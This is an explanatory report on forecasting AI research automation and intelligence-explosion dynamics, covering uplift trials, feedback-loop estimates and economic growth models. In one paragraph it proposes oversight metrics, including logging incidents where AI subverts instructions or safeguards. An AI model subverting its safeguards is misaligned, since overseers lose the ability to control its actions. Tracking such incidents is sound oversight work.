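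People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned real tasks from open-source projects to be done with or without AI. The experienced developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports, because the tools it tested came out before today's coding agents.

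METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and found a speed-up of about 6% across the sample, which is probably too low. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers are the ones AI helps most, the trial underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

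Randomised trials of uplift get harder as AI gets more useful, because they need people willing to work without it. METR (2026) plans shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and will also study records of how developers use AI.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Tests with a fixed goal show the fastest progress. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

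Anthropic has also tested agents on a complete research project, asking them to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

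The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the work turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion to what the researcher did in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. The increase is more informative than either score, because Anthropic selected only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. The test therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers overall.

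Independent researchers got less impressive results when they tested agents on open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A later run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit Anthropic's own view that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals. Research taste therefore remains the least tested part of AI's research ability, even though the AI Futures Model treats it as the key to progress after coding is automated.

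### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to make a rough estimate of whether AI progress can already accelerate by itself. They rearranged the loop condition into three parts that forecasters can try to measure:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1.

The *return to research*, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have two measures of research effort, the leading companies' staff and the world's supply of AI chips. The return is therefore about ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

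The last term describes how far the ECI rises when algorithms improve. Comparisons of models trained with different amounts of computation suggest that it rises 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of training computation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points.

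Those two values leave only the middle term unknown. It must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

This threshold follows from a year of progress, in which algorithms triple in efficiency and so add 7.1 points to the ECI. With a return of 1, research effort must also triple to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. If each point adds 15% to research effort, AI supplies that entire increase. At 9%, AI multiplies effort by only 1.9, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

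To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the poll of Anthropic's staff might suggest, the gain per point was

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.56, well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

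The arbitrary units of the ECI don't affect this result. If Epoch AI doubled every score, the 16 points would become 32 and the gain per point would halve, but each improvement in algorithms would also add twice as many points.

### What if the inputs are wrong?

Every input to the estimate is uncertain, so the table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the loop strength in the last column is above 1.

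| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Tenfold a year, with a smaller effect on the ECI | 12% | 9% | 0.74 |
| Research effort doubled instead of quadrupling | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
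| All the uplift came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |

The result depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate for the initial stage of training, but also cite Ho's estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when later stages are included. Using Ho's figure would raise the return to research to 2.1 and put the loop above the threshold.

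However, a tenfold rate doesn't fit well with the other inputs. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and training computation grew fourfold, the ECI should rise by 6.5 × (ln 10 + ln 4), or 24 points a year, but it has risen by about 15. The original threefold rate gives 16 points. Tenfold progress would match the observed trend only if the 6.5 were about 4.1, which would make the loop strength 0.74.

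The return to research could also be lower than 1. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this kind of computing made up 5% of a company's research spending and grew a hundredfold in a year while all other inputs tripled, the return would fall to 0.86 and the gain needed per point would rise to 18%. No company has published its spending on AI labour.

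The fourfold uplift is probably too high for this purpose, because Anthropic's staff estimated only their own output and research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, which was roughly the share of staff salaries in the cost of training leading models, quadrupling labour productivity raises total effort only 1.6 times. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the 16 points to reach the threshold. Even the eightfold increase in code, taken at face value, would give only 13% per point.

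Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain from what companies spend on AI labour. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending indicates how much it contributes to research. They cite data implying that each ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI labour. For each point to add 15% to total research effort, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending. At a 5% share, each point would add about 1%. Companies may not have adjusted their budgets to these new tools yet, but this method also suggests that 9% is too high.

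The estimate's biggest weakness is that 9% is an average. AI helped researchers little at the start of the period and a lot at the end, so the latest ECI points probably added more than the earlier ones. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight quadrupled research effort, the recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain is probably increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

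Newer data are mixed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes an August risk report in which Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If research effort rose by less than a factor of two, the gain averaged below 4% per point over the 16 points. Speed may also rise less than proportionally with effort. With the value of λ used earlier, 0.6, doubling the speed of research takes about 3.2 times the effort, which is still only 7% per point.

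Anthropic's August statement is compatible with the fourfold uplift its staff reported in March. If AI quadruples each researcher's output but experiments still depend on a limited supply of chips, research as a whole may not even double in speed. However, the sharp rise in AI-led work and in spending on coding agents suggests that the gain per point is increasing. The loop was probably still too weak to sustain acceleration in August 2026, but we can't tell from this evidence how quickly it is strengthening.

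### Better measures of automation

AI companies could measure many of the missing numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics covering the extent of automation, its effect on AI progress, and people's ability to oversee the work. Companies could start by tracking how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time, and how much computing power goes to each use. A more revealing metric is the *capital share*, the part of research spending that goes to capital such as chips rather than to people. It should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments.

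Other metrics deal with control. Companies would record when AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, and any incidents where it subverts instructions or safeguards. They would also check finished work for mistakes that reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics, because a company that gives AI more important decisions while finding more defects in its work has a problem that neither figure would show alone. Since much of this information is commercially sensitive, governments could collect it confidentially and publish industry totals.

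Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks involved in AI research. The O\*NET database is too vague for this purpose. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything they do. Epoch AI's list instead has entries such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge.

Epoch AI rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 2 AI assists a person, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task while a person supervises. Repeating the ratings would show whether AI was taking over the whole research process or only the coding. But the ratings are subjective, and automation may remove some tasks and create others. For example, AI systems doing research might never need to write memos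 for their colleagues, so failing to automate memo-writing wouldn't slow their research.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, then compares their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would help show whether computing power was limiting research. Neither proposal directly measures how much a more capable model adds to research effort.

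Better data may not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and so may interpret the same evidence differently.

### How long could an acceleration stay hidden?

A real acceleration could be hard to see in public data at first. Suppose the best ECI score has been rising by 15 points a year and starts rising by 20. After three months it would be only 1.25 points above the old trend, which is about the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Companies also release models at irregular intervals and use some internally before outsiders can test them.

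Changes in computing power could hide an acceleration for much longer. If algorithms began to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, that would add about 4.5 ECI points a year. But if growth in training computation slowed from fourfold to twofold a year at the same time, that would cancel the gain, and the ECI would keep rising at its old rate. Forecasters can only distinguish this from steady algorithmic progress if they know how much computing power went into the models.

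Li and colleagues studied how soon an ideal observer could detect an acceleration. In their model, research produces improvements at random times. The average wait between improvements stays the same if progress is steady and shrinks with each improvement if progress is accelerating. The observer sees every improvement and knows the original rate and how strong any acceleration would be. The table shows how long the observer needs to tell the two cases apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

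| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time to detection | Expected time left before explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The waits between improvements vary so much at random that a few short ones could easily be luck. If each improvement doubles capability, the average wait shrinks by about 24% each time, from 4.5 months to 3.4 and then 2.6. The observer needs nine improvements to be confident, and by then over 90% of the expected time before the explosion has passed. The signal is clearer much earlier if progress comes in many small improvements instead.

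The dates depend on several assumptions, including an r of about 1.4 and no shortage of computing power. Li and colleagues present them as illustrations, not forecasts. Real observers don't know the original rate or the strength of the acceleration, and they see occasional model releases instead of every improvement, all of which would delay detection. But a company can also use information that the model leaves out, such as how much its research slows when it takes AI away from some teams.

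## Can one model forecast both?

Economists and forecasters have built models that combine the equations for an intelligence explosion, which describe only AI research, with the task-based model of displacement, which takes a machine's abilities as given. In these combined models, one set of assumptions produces both a path for AI progress and a path for output, work or wages. The models' results range from growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 to infinite output within six years, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

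### The compute-centric model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, so the estimate does not require that firms have actually automated them.

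The model tracks progress through *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in the largest training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

If all three factors double, effective compute rises eightfold. Davidson assumes that enough computing power could have produced fully capable AI even with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

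He then calculated how fast developers would cover that distance, adding more detail at each step.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also does some of the work | 5 |
| Median of many runs with different assumptions | 3 |

In this model, AI does work in algorithm research, chip research and the wider economy. Its work in the wider economy raises GDP, which pays for larger training runs. Together these effects cut the estimate from 12 years to five. Davidson also allows that AI research may be easier to automate than other work, which reduces the median from about four years to three.

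In the same runs, research tasks take longer to go from 20% to 100% automatable, with a median of 4.3 years compared with 2.9 for the whole economy, because research reaches 20% earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, it can often already do most AI research.

The result depends mainly on the size of the gap in effective compute. In Davidson's simple calculation, effective compute grows about threefold a year on average, so a tenfold gap takes two years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap takes 16. He has only weak evidence about the gap, from machine learning and biology, and the central 80% of his runs range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

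The speed looks too low by recent standards. If training computation grows at least fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows at least twelvefold, and a 10,000-fold gap takes less than four years to close, even without extra help from AI. But Davidson expected growth to slow, because a company already using a large share of the world's AI chips for one training run can't keep increasing that share.

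The model leaves out data and the delay between developing a system and deploying it. Davidson used his judgement to adjust his own forecast for such omissions. His median stayed at three years, but he gave a 10% chance that the transition would take more than 20.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Davidson's model gives paths for GDP and automatable tasks, while Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) focuses on wages. It divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a spreadsheet is near the bottom, and walking over uneven ground is much higher. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially at a fixed rate.

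People always have some work that machines can't do if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be. But if the capacity of the human brain limits that complexity, machines can do all of these tasks after a certain date.

Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. To take over a task, firms need machines as well as the ability to build them. While machines are scarce relative to the tasks they could do, people have to do some of those tasks too, and they earn no more than a machine that does the same work. While machines are plentiful, people do only what machines can't, and their labour is scarce and well paid. Wages fall to the machine's level when the automated share of tasks reaches

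k ÷ (1 + k),

where k is capital per worker, in units that can each do as much of a task as one worker can. Korinek and Suh start with a k of 4.6, so the threshold is 82%.

Wages start to fall well before that. If capital stays at its starting level, their equations give the following results, with output and wages both starting at 100.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 |
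| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% | 131 | 36 |

Investment can reverse this. If the capital stock doubles by the time machines can do 80% of tasks, the wage is 119 instead of 44.

In the long run, capital can grow by up to 18% a year with the values that Korinek and Suh chose. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year, wages grow twice as fast as it shrinks. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation makes them grow more slowly. Above 18%, capital can't grow fast enough and wages collapse. These thresholds are high because each unit of capital in the model produces half a unit of output every year. In an economy that couldn't build machines so quickly, wages would collapse at a slower rate of automation.

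Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, output and wages grow by about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. When machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20. When full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. A forecaster who saw only the first few years couldn't tell this temporary collapse from a permanent one.

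A fixed resource such as land or minerals makes workers worse off because it limits how much capital is worth building. If a tenth of output goes to the owners of such a resource, wages peak after about ten years even in the slowest scenario.

Korinek and Suh also let machines do research, which raises the productivity of the whole economy. Research tasks can be easier or harder to automate than production tasks. In this version output goes to infinity in finite time once

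share of research automated > β × (1 − share of production automated),

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the Jones equation. If β is 4, which matches the estimate of r = 0.25 for the US economy when λ is 1, automating all research isn't enough. Machines must also do more than 75% of production, because research needs capital and production has to supply it.

This is an explosion in output but not quite an intelligence explosion, because AI never speeds up its own improvement. The complexity that machines can handle rises at the same fixed rate in every scenario, however much research they do.

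### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) makes AI's abilities depend on investment instead. The simulation, which anyone can run online, has three linked parts. In the first, spending on chips, data centres and research increases effective compute. In the second, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. In the third, people, AI and other capital produce output, some of which funds further spending in the first part.

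Users of GATE can change how much effective compute full automation requires, how easily AI can substitute for people, how fast returns to research diminish, and how costly it is to build factories and data centres quickly. It also includes physical limits, such as energy supply and the heat that huge-scale computing would release.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Real investors don't know whether a data centre will pay off, and they don't receive all the benefits of their research. Epoch AI provides optional settings for both, and expects uncertainty to lower investment and slow automation. The basic version is therefore better suited to estimating what an economy could do than what investors will do.

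GATE treats workers even more simply. It assumes either that all displaced workers move immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do, or that they all leave the labour force for good. The real outcome is almost certainly somewhere in between, so GATE can't forecast unemployment, but it can show how much output depends on whether displaced workers find new work.

Epoch AI acknowledges other gaps in GATE. The model can't estimate how research outside AI affects productivity. It doesn't model the creation of new tasks, so reinstatement can't offset automation. It also doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive work, or account for shortages of training data or people choosing to work less as they get richer. Epoch AI presents GATE as an early tool for exploring scenarios.

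### When AI pays for its own chips

GATE's cycle of output and investment is an *economic feedback loop*. AI earns money, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can work within a single company as well as a whole economy, and that it is clearly already operating at AI companies. It can also combine with the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms.

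Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived a general condition for such combinations. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, progress accelerates by itself when three numbers add up to more than 1:

research loop + training loop + research-spending loop > 1.

In the *research loop*, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms further. In the *training loop*, more capable AI earns revenue, which buys more training chips and data. In the *research-spending loop*, revenue buys chips to run experiments and AI researchers, which produce better algorithms.

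As an illustration, suppose a 1% increase in each of these has the following effect. None of the numbers is an estimate.

| 1% more or better | Effect |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Capability rises by 1% |
| Capability | Algorithmic improvement speeds up by 0.3% |
| Capability | Revenue rises by 0.5% |
| Training chips and data | Capability rises by 0.4% |
| Chips for research | Algorithmic improvement speeds up by 0.3% |

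Suppose also that β is 0.5. Then 1% more research effort can keep algorithms growing at the same percentage rate when they are 2% better, so we divide by 0.5 in both loops that pass through algorithms:

- research loop: 1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6
- training loop: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- research-spending loop: 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3

The research loop alone is too weak to sustain acceleration, and so are the two economic loops, which add up to 0.5. All three loops together add up to 1.1, so progress accelerates. A forecaster who tested the research and economic processes separately would have concluded that neither could take off.

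The calculation assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% faster purchases of chips and data. It also gives no dates. An AI company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has trained a model with it, but it may wait years for a new data centre and the power station to supply it. Ord's point about the time each round takes seems especially relevant to a loop that depends on construction.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate how much automation would make growth explosive across the whole economy. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, growth becomes explosive at only 13%. Automating 8% doubles steady growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in ordinary production, because chip research has historically had much weaker diminishing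 returns than other research.

In their most dramatic calculation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. An economy that only just meets the condition could take many decades to reach that point.

These results depend on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, which means each task keeps a fixed share of spending however cheap it becomes. Under this assumption, if AI makes 13% of tasks a thousand times more productive, total output is multiplied by 2.5. If it makes them a million times more productive, output is multiplied by 6. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by only 15% in both cases. The 13% threshold shows how powerful the loops could be without bottlenecks, but it isn't a forecast of when growth will explode.

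### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds its model around bottlenecks. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1, so every task is essential and the slowest ones, called *weak links*, limit total output. For example, a hospital with instant, perfect diagnosis still can't treat more patients than its nurses can look after.

An economy with ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 shows how strong the effect can be. The table gives total output relative to its starting level if AI does unlimited amounts of some tasks and people do the rest as productively as before.

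| Tasks that AI makes unlimited | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 of 10 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 9 of 10 | 10 times | 100 times |
| All 10 | No limit | No limit |

Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. The table also shows that displacement can limit growth. If workers lose nine tasks and can't retrain for the tenth, the economy produces a tenth of what it could have.

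Jones and Tonetti based their model on American history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Automation helps mainly by moving a task from a worker who improves slowly to a machine that improves fast. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the private sector would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity.

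They then add a feedback loop in which machines take over tasks in research as well as production, research yields better machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but not until machines take over the last weak links, around 2060.

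The historical estimates are precise but uncertain, and Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. They also had to assume that businesses automate tasks where labour costs are above average.

A larger problem is that the past may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will take over new tasks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the model, notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the model's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner. This is one writer's judgement, but it shows that the growth forecast depends on the assumed pace of automation. A combine harvester can't do a farm's accounts, whereas a more capable AI system may take over many unrelated tasks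 at once.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because each weak link then disappears before it can hold back the economy for long. The two teams therefore disagree less about how the economy works than their headline results suggest. The evidence favours Jones and Tonetti on substitution. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, though this isn't quite the same as the elasticity between tasks. Neither team has direct evidence on how fast AI will take over the last and hardest tasks.

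The bottlenecks that slow an explosion also support the wages of people who do the remaining work, but this support can end abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the elasticity is only 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

### When algorithms accelerate and the economy doesn't

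The 2023 compute-centric model, Korinek and Suh's model and GATE each use a single measure of AI progress to determine which tasks AI can do. Some tasks are harder than others, but any advance in AI brings all of them closer to automation. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones.

Better algorithms improve both narrow and broad capabilities, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. The loop condition for algorithms therefore stays the same, except that the second loop runs through narrow capability. Broad capability doesn't appear in the condition, so AI could be bad at calming angry customers without slowing the research.

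Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement carries over to it, and on whether that share changes. Suppose that making algorithms 1% more efficient now raises broad capability by 1%, but that the effect shrinks by 0.3% for every 1% that algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this change a *superelasticity*, and here it is −0.3. Broad capability accelerates only if

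research total + superelasticity > 1,

where the research total is the sum in the loop condition. If it is 1.1, algorithms accelerate, but the sum for broad capability is only 0.8.

By the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, they are improving at twice their original percentage rate. But each improvement adds only an eighth as much to broad capability as it did at first, so broad capability grows at a quarter of its original rate even though AI research is accelerating.

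A shortage of data could shrink the effect. AI can practise on any number of research problems that can be checked quickly, but finding out whether a marketing plan worked may take months, and the company that tried it may keep the result to itself. More efficient algorithms don't supply those results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work. They think this is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

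In this case output would not accelerate, because it depends on broad capability. We would also have no reason to expect job losses to accelerate across the economy, though programmers would be more exposed than most. The model shows only that this outcome is possible. Nobody has measured how the effect on broad capability changes as algorithms improve, and that effect could grow instead of shrinking.

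The economic loops would also add little to an acceleration in narrow capabilities, because AI that customers don't find more useful brings in little extra revenue to spend on chips. With no extra revenue, the three loops in the earlier illustration would add up to 0.6 instead of 1.1, and progress would slow down. A narrow acceleration therefore needs a research loop strong enough to sustain it alone.

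## Will mass automation or automated AI research come first?

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known case that mass automation will come first, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all described research and development (R&D) as a main way AI would change the world. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to displace workers in many industries, visibly and on a large scale, before it can take over research completely. Their opponents expect AI companies to automate their own research while most other jobs have changed little.

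### The argument from past growth

Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett split that growth into its sources using official statistics and Fieldhouse and Mertens's study of public research.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Private R&D | 0.2 |
| Public R&D | 0.2 |
| Other growth in total factor productivity | 0.4 |
| More capital per worker, and everything else | 1.1 |
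| Total | 1.9 |

R&D accounted for only about a fifth of productivity gains. The rest came from things like better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge between firms.

Erdil and Barnett then compare how strongly output responds to labour and to R&D. The output elasticity of labour is about 0.6 in the US, so 10% more labour raises output by about 6%. They put the elasticity for R&D at roughly a fifth of that. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity (TFP), its elasticity would be about 0.3. They accept that AI that did only R&D would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they think the same AI would be worth more doing everything else.

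Firms also have weak incentives to use AI for research. A company usually captures only a little of a discovery's value, because competitors copy it, but keeps much more of the benefit from automating its billing department. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect firms to use most AI systems for ordinary work.

Their figures probably understate R&D's contribution to growth, because much of the new capital consisted of machines that someone had to invent. In the standard growth model, with labour's elasticity at 0.6, each extra point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.7 points to labour productivity growth, since better technology makes more capital worth building. R&D would then account for about a third of growth rather than a fifth, which is still a minority.

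A bigger problem is that elasticities compare equal percentage increases. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Raising all labour by 1% costs 20 times as much as raising R&D labour by 1%, but by Erdil and Barnett's figures it adds only five times as much output. A dollar spent on R&D labour therefore adds four times as much output as a dollar spent on labour in general, or twice as much if half the output of R&D comes from equipment. As long as AI workers are scarce, society would gain most by using them in research.

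Firms that capture less than a quarter of the value of their research would still use AI systems outside research, and in most industries firms may well capture less than that. But an AI company that finds a better algorithm can use it at once on its own chips and keep it secret for a while. The argument about incentives is therefore weakest for AI research, the kind that could cause an intelligence explosion.

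None of this shows which will come first. AI could take over AI research in 2028, and nearly all AI revenue could still come from office work in 2035.

### Which skills does research need?

The prediction about which will come first depends mostly on a claim about the skills research requires. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists and judged whether AI could do each one with abstract reasoning alone, which for them includes writing, coding and mathematics. They judged that it could do six, such as writing journal articles and grant applications. Only one of the six, standardising drug doses and manufacturing methods, was among the five most important tasks. Other tasks involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or operating electron microscopes. Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and they concluded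 that much research requires physical work or complex use of a computer.

AI that could do everything on such a list could also do most other jobs. They infer that a large share of ordinary workers will lose work to AI before scientists do.

Medical research is a poor model for AI research, though, because AI researchers do almost all their work on computers. They have few of the physical tasks, such as preparing tissue samples, that make laboratory science so hard to automate.

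A narrower version of the argument still holds. Erdil and Barnett also answered no for planning and directing studies, which requires judgement and persistence more than manual skill. AI researchers need judgement and persistence too, because they run projects for months, change the plan when an experiment fails and coordinate with colleagues. An AI system that could do all this could probably do a lot of office work, but it still couldn't nurse a patient or repair a roof. Automating AI research would therefore have to wait only for the skills that many desk jobs need.

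Even if AI became able to do AI research and most other jobs on the same day, it would probably start doing the research sooner. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training finishes, while a hospital may spend years on procurement, testing and regulation. AI companies also pay very high salaries. An AI system that costs $300,000 a year to run would save money if it replaced a researcher on $1 million, but not if it replaced a bookkeeper on $60,000. Running costs tend to fall quickly, so the difference in salaries may not matter for long.

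Adoption data support this reply. By mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, while only 22% of US firms reported using AI at all. AI companies don't face the delays that other employers do, though adopting a tool early doesn't guarantee fast research.

### How quickly can AI check its results?

AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can score its attempts, and some AI research is like this. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on reasonably difficult software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take people years or even decades. The forecast covers only tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. At 90% reliability, it falls to tasks that would take people hours or days.

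Choosing what to research is much harder to score. Paleka, who expects AI research to change before other work, concedes this in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. Evidence that an idea was good is rare and may arrive long after someone proposed it, so AI has little to learn from. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that AI is much better at the engineering than at judging what makes a good result. Quick checking is therefore a good reason to expect AI to automate part of AI research early, but not all of it.

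Research might also tolerate mistakes better than other work. One excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon who operates correctly 95% of the time is dangerous. How much this helps depends on the cost of testing ideas. If one idea in 50 works, a success costs $50,000 on average when each test costs $1,000, but $50 million when each test needs a $1 million training run. Small experiments therefore suit an unreliable AI researcher far better than large ones.

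### Does past growth limit a feedback loop?

The 0.4 points that R&D added each year came from human researchers, who take decades to raise and educate. If AI multiplied research effort by ten, and the contribution rises with effort to the power of 0.6 (the value of λ used earlier), R&D would at first add 1.6 points a year. If the results then made AI a better researcher, effort would rise again. An average over 1988 to 2022 can't show how far that process would go, because nothing like it happened in those years.

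Erdil and Barnett also think AI software progress could be about as likely as not to feed on itself if researchers were its only input, but they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop it. Using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, they calculate that the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting results later showed how hard it is to get one. If computing power and researchers turn out to be good substitutes, Erdil and Barnett lose one of their main reasons for expecting mass automation to come first.

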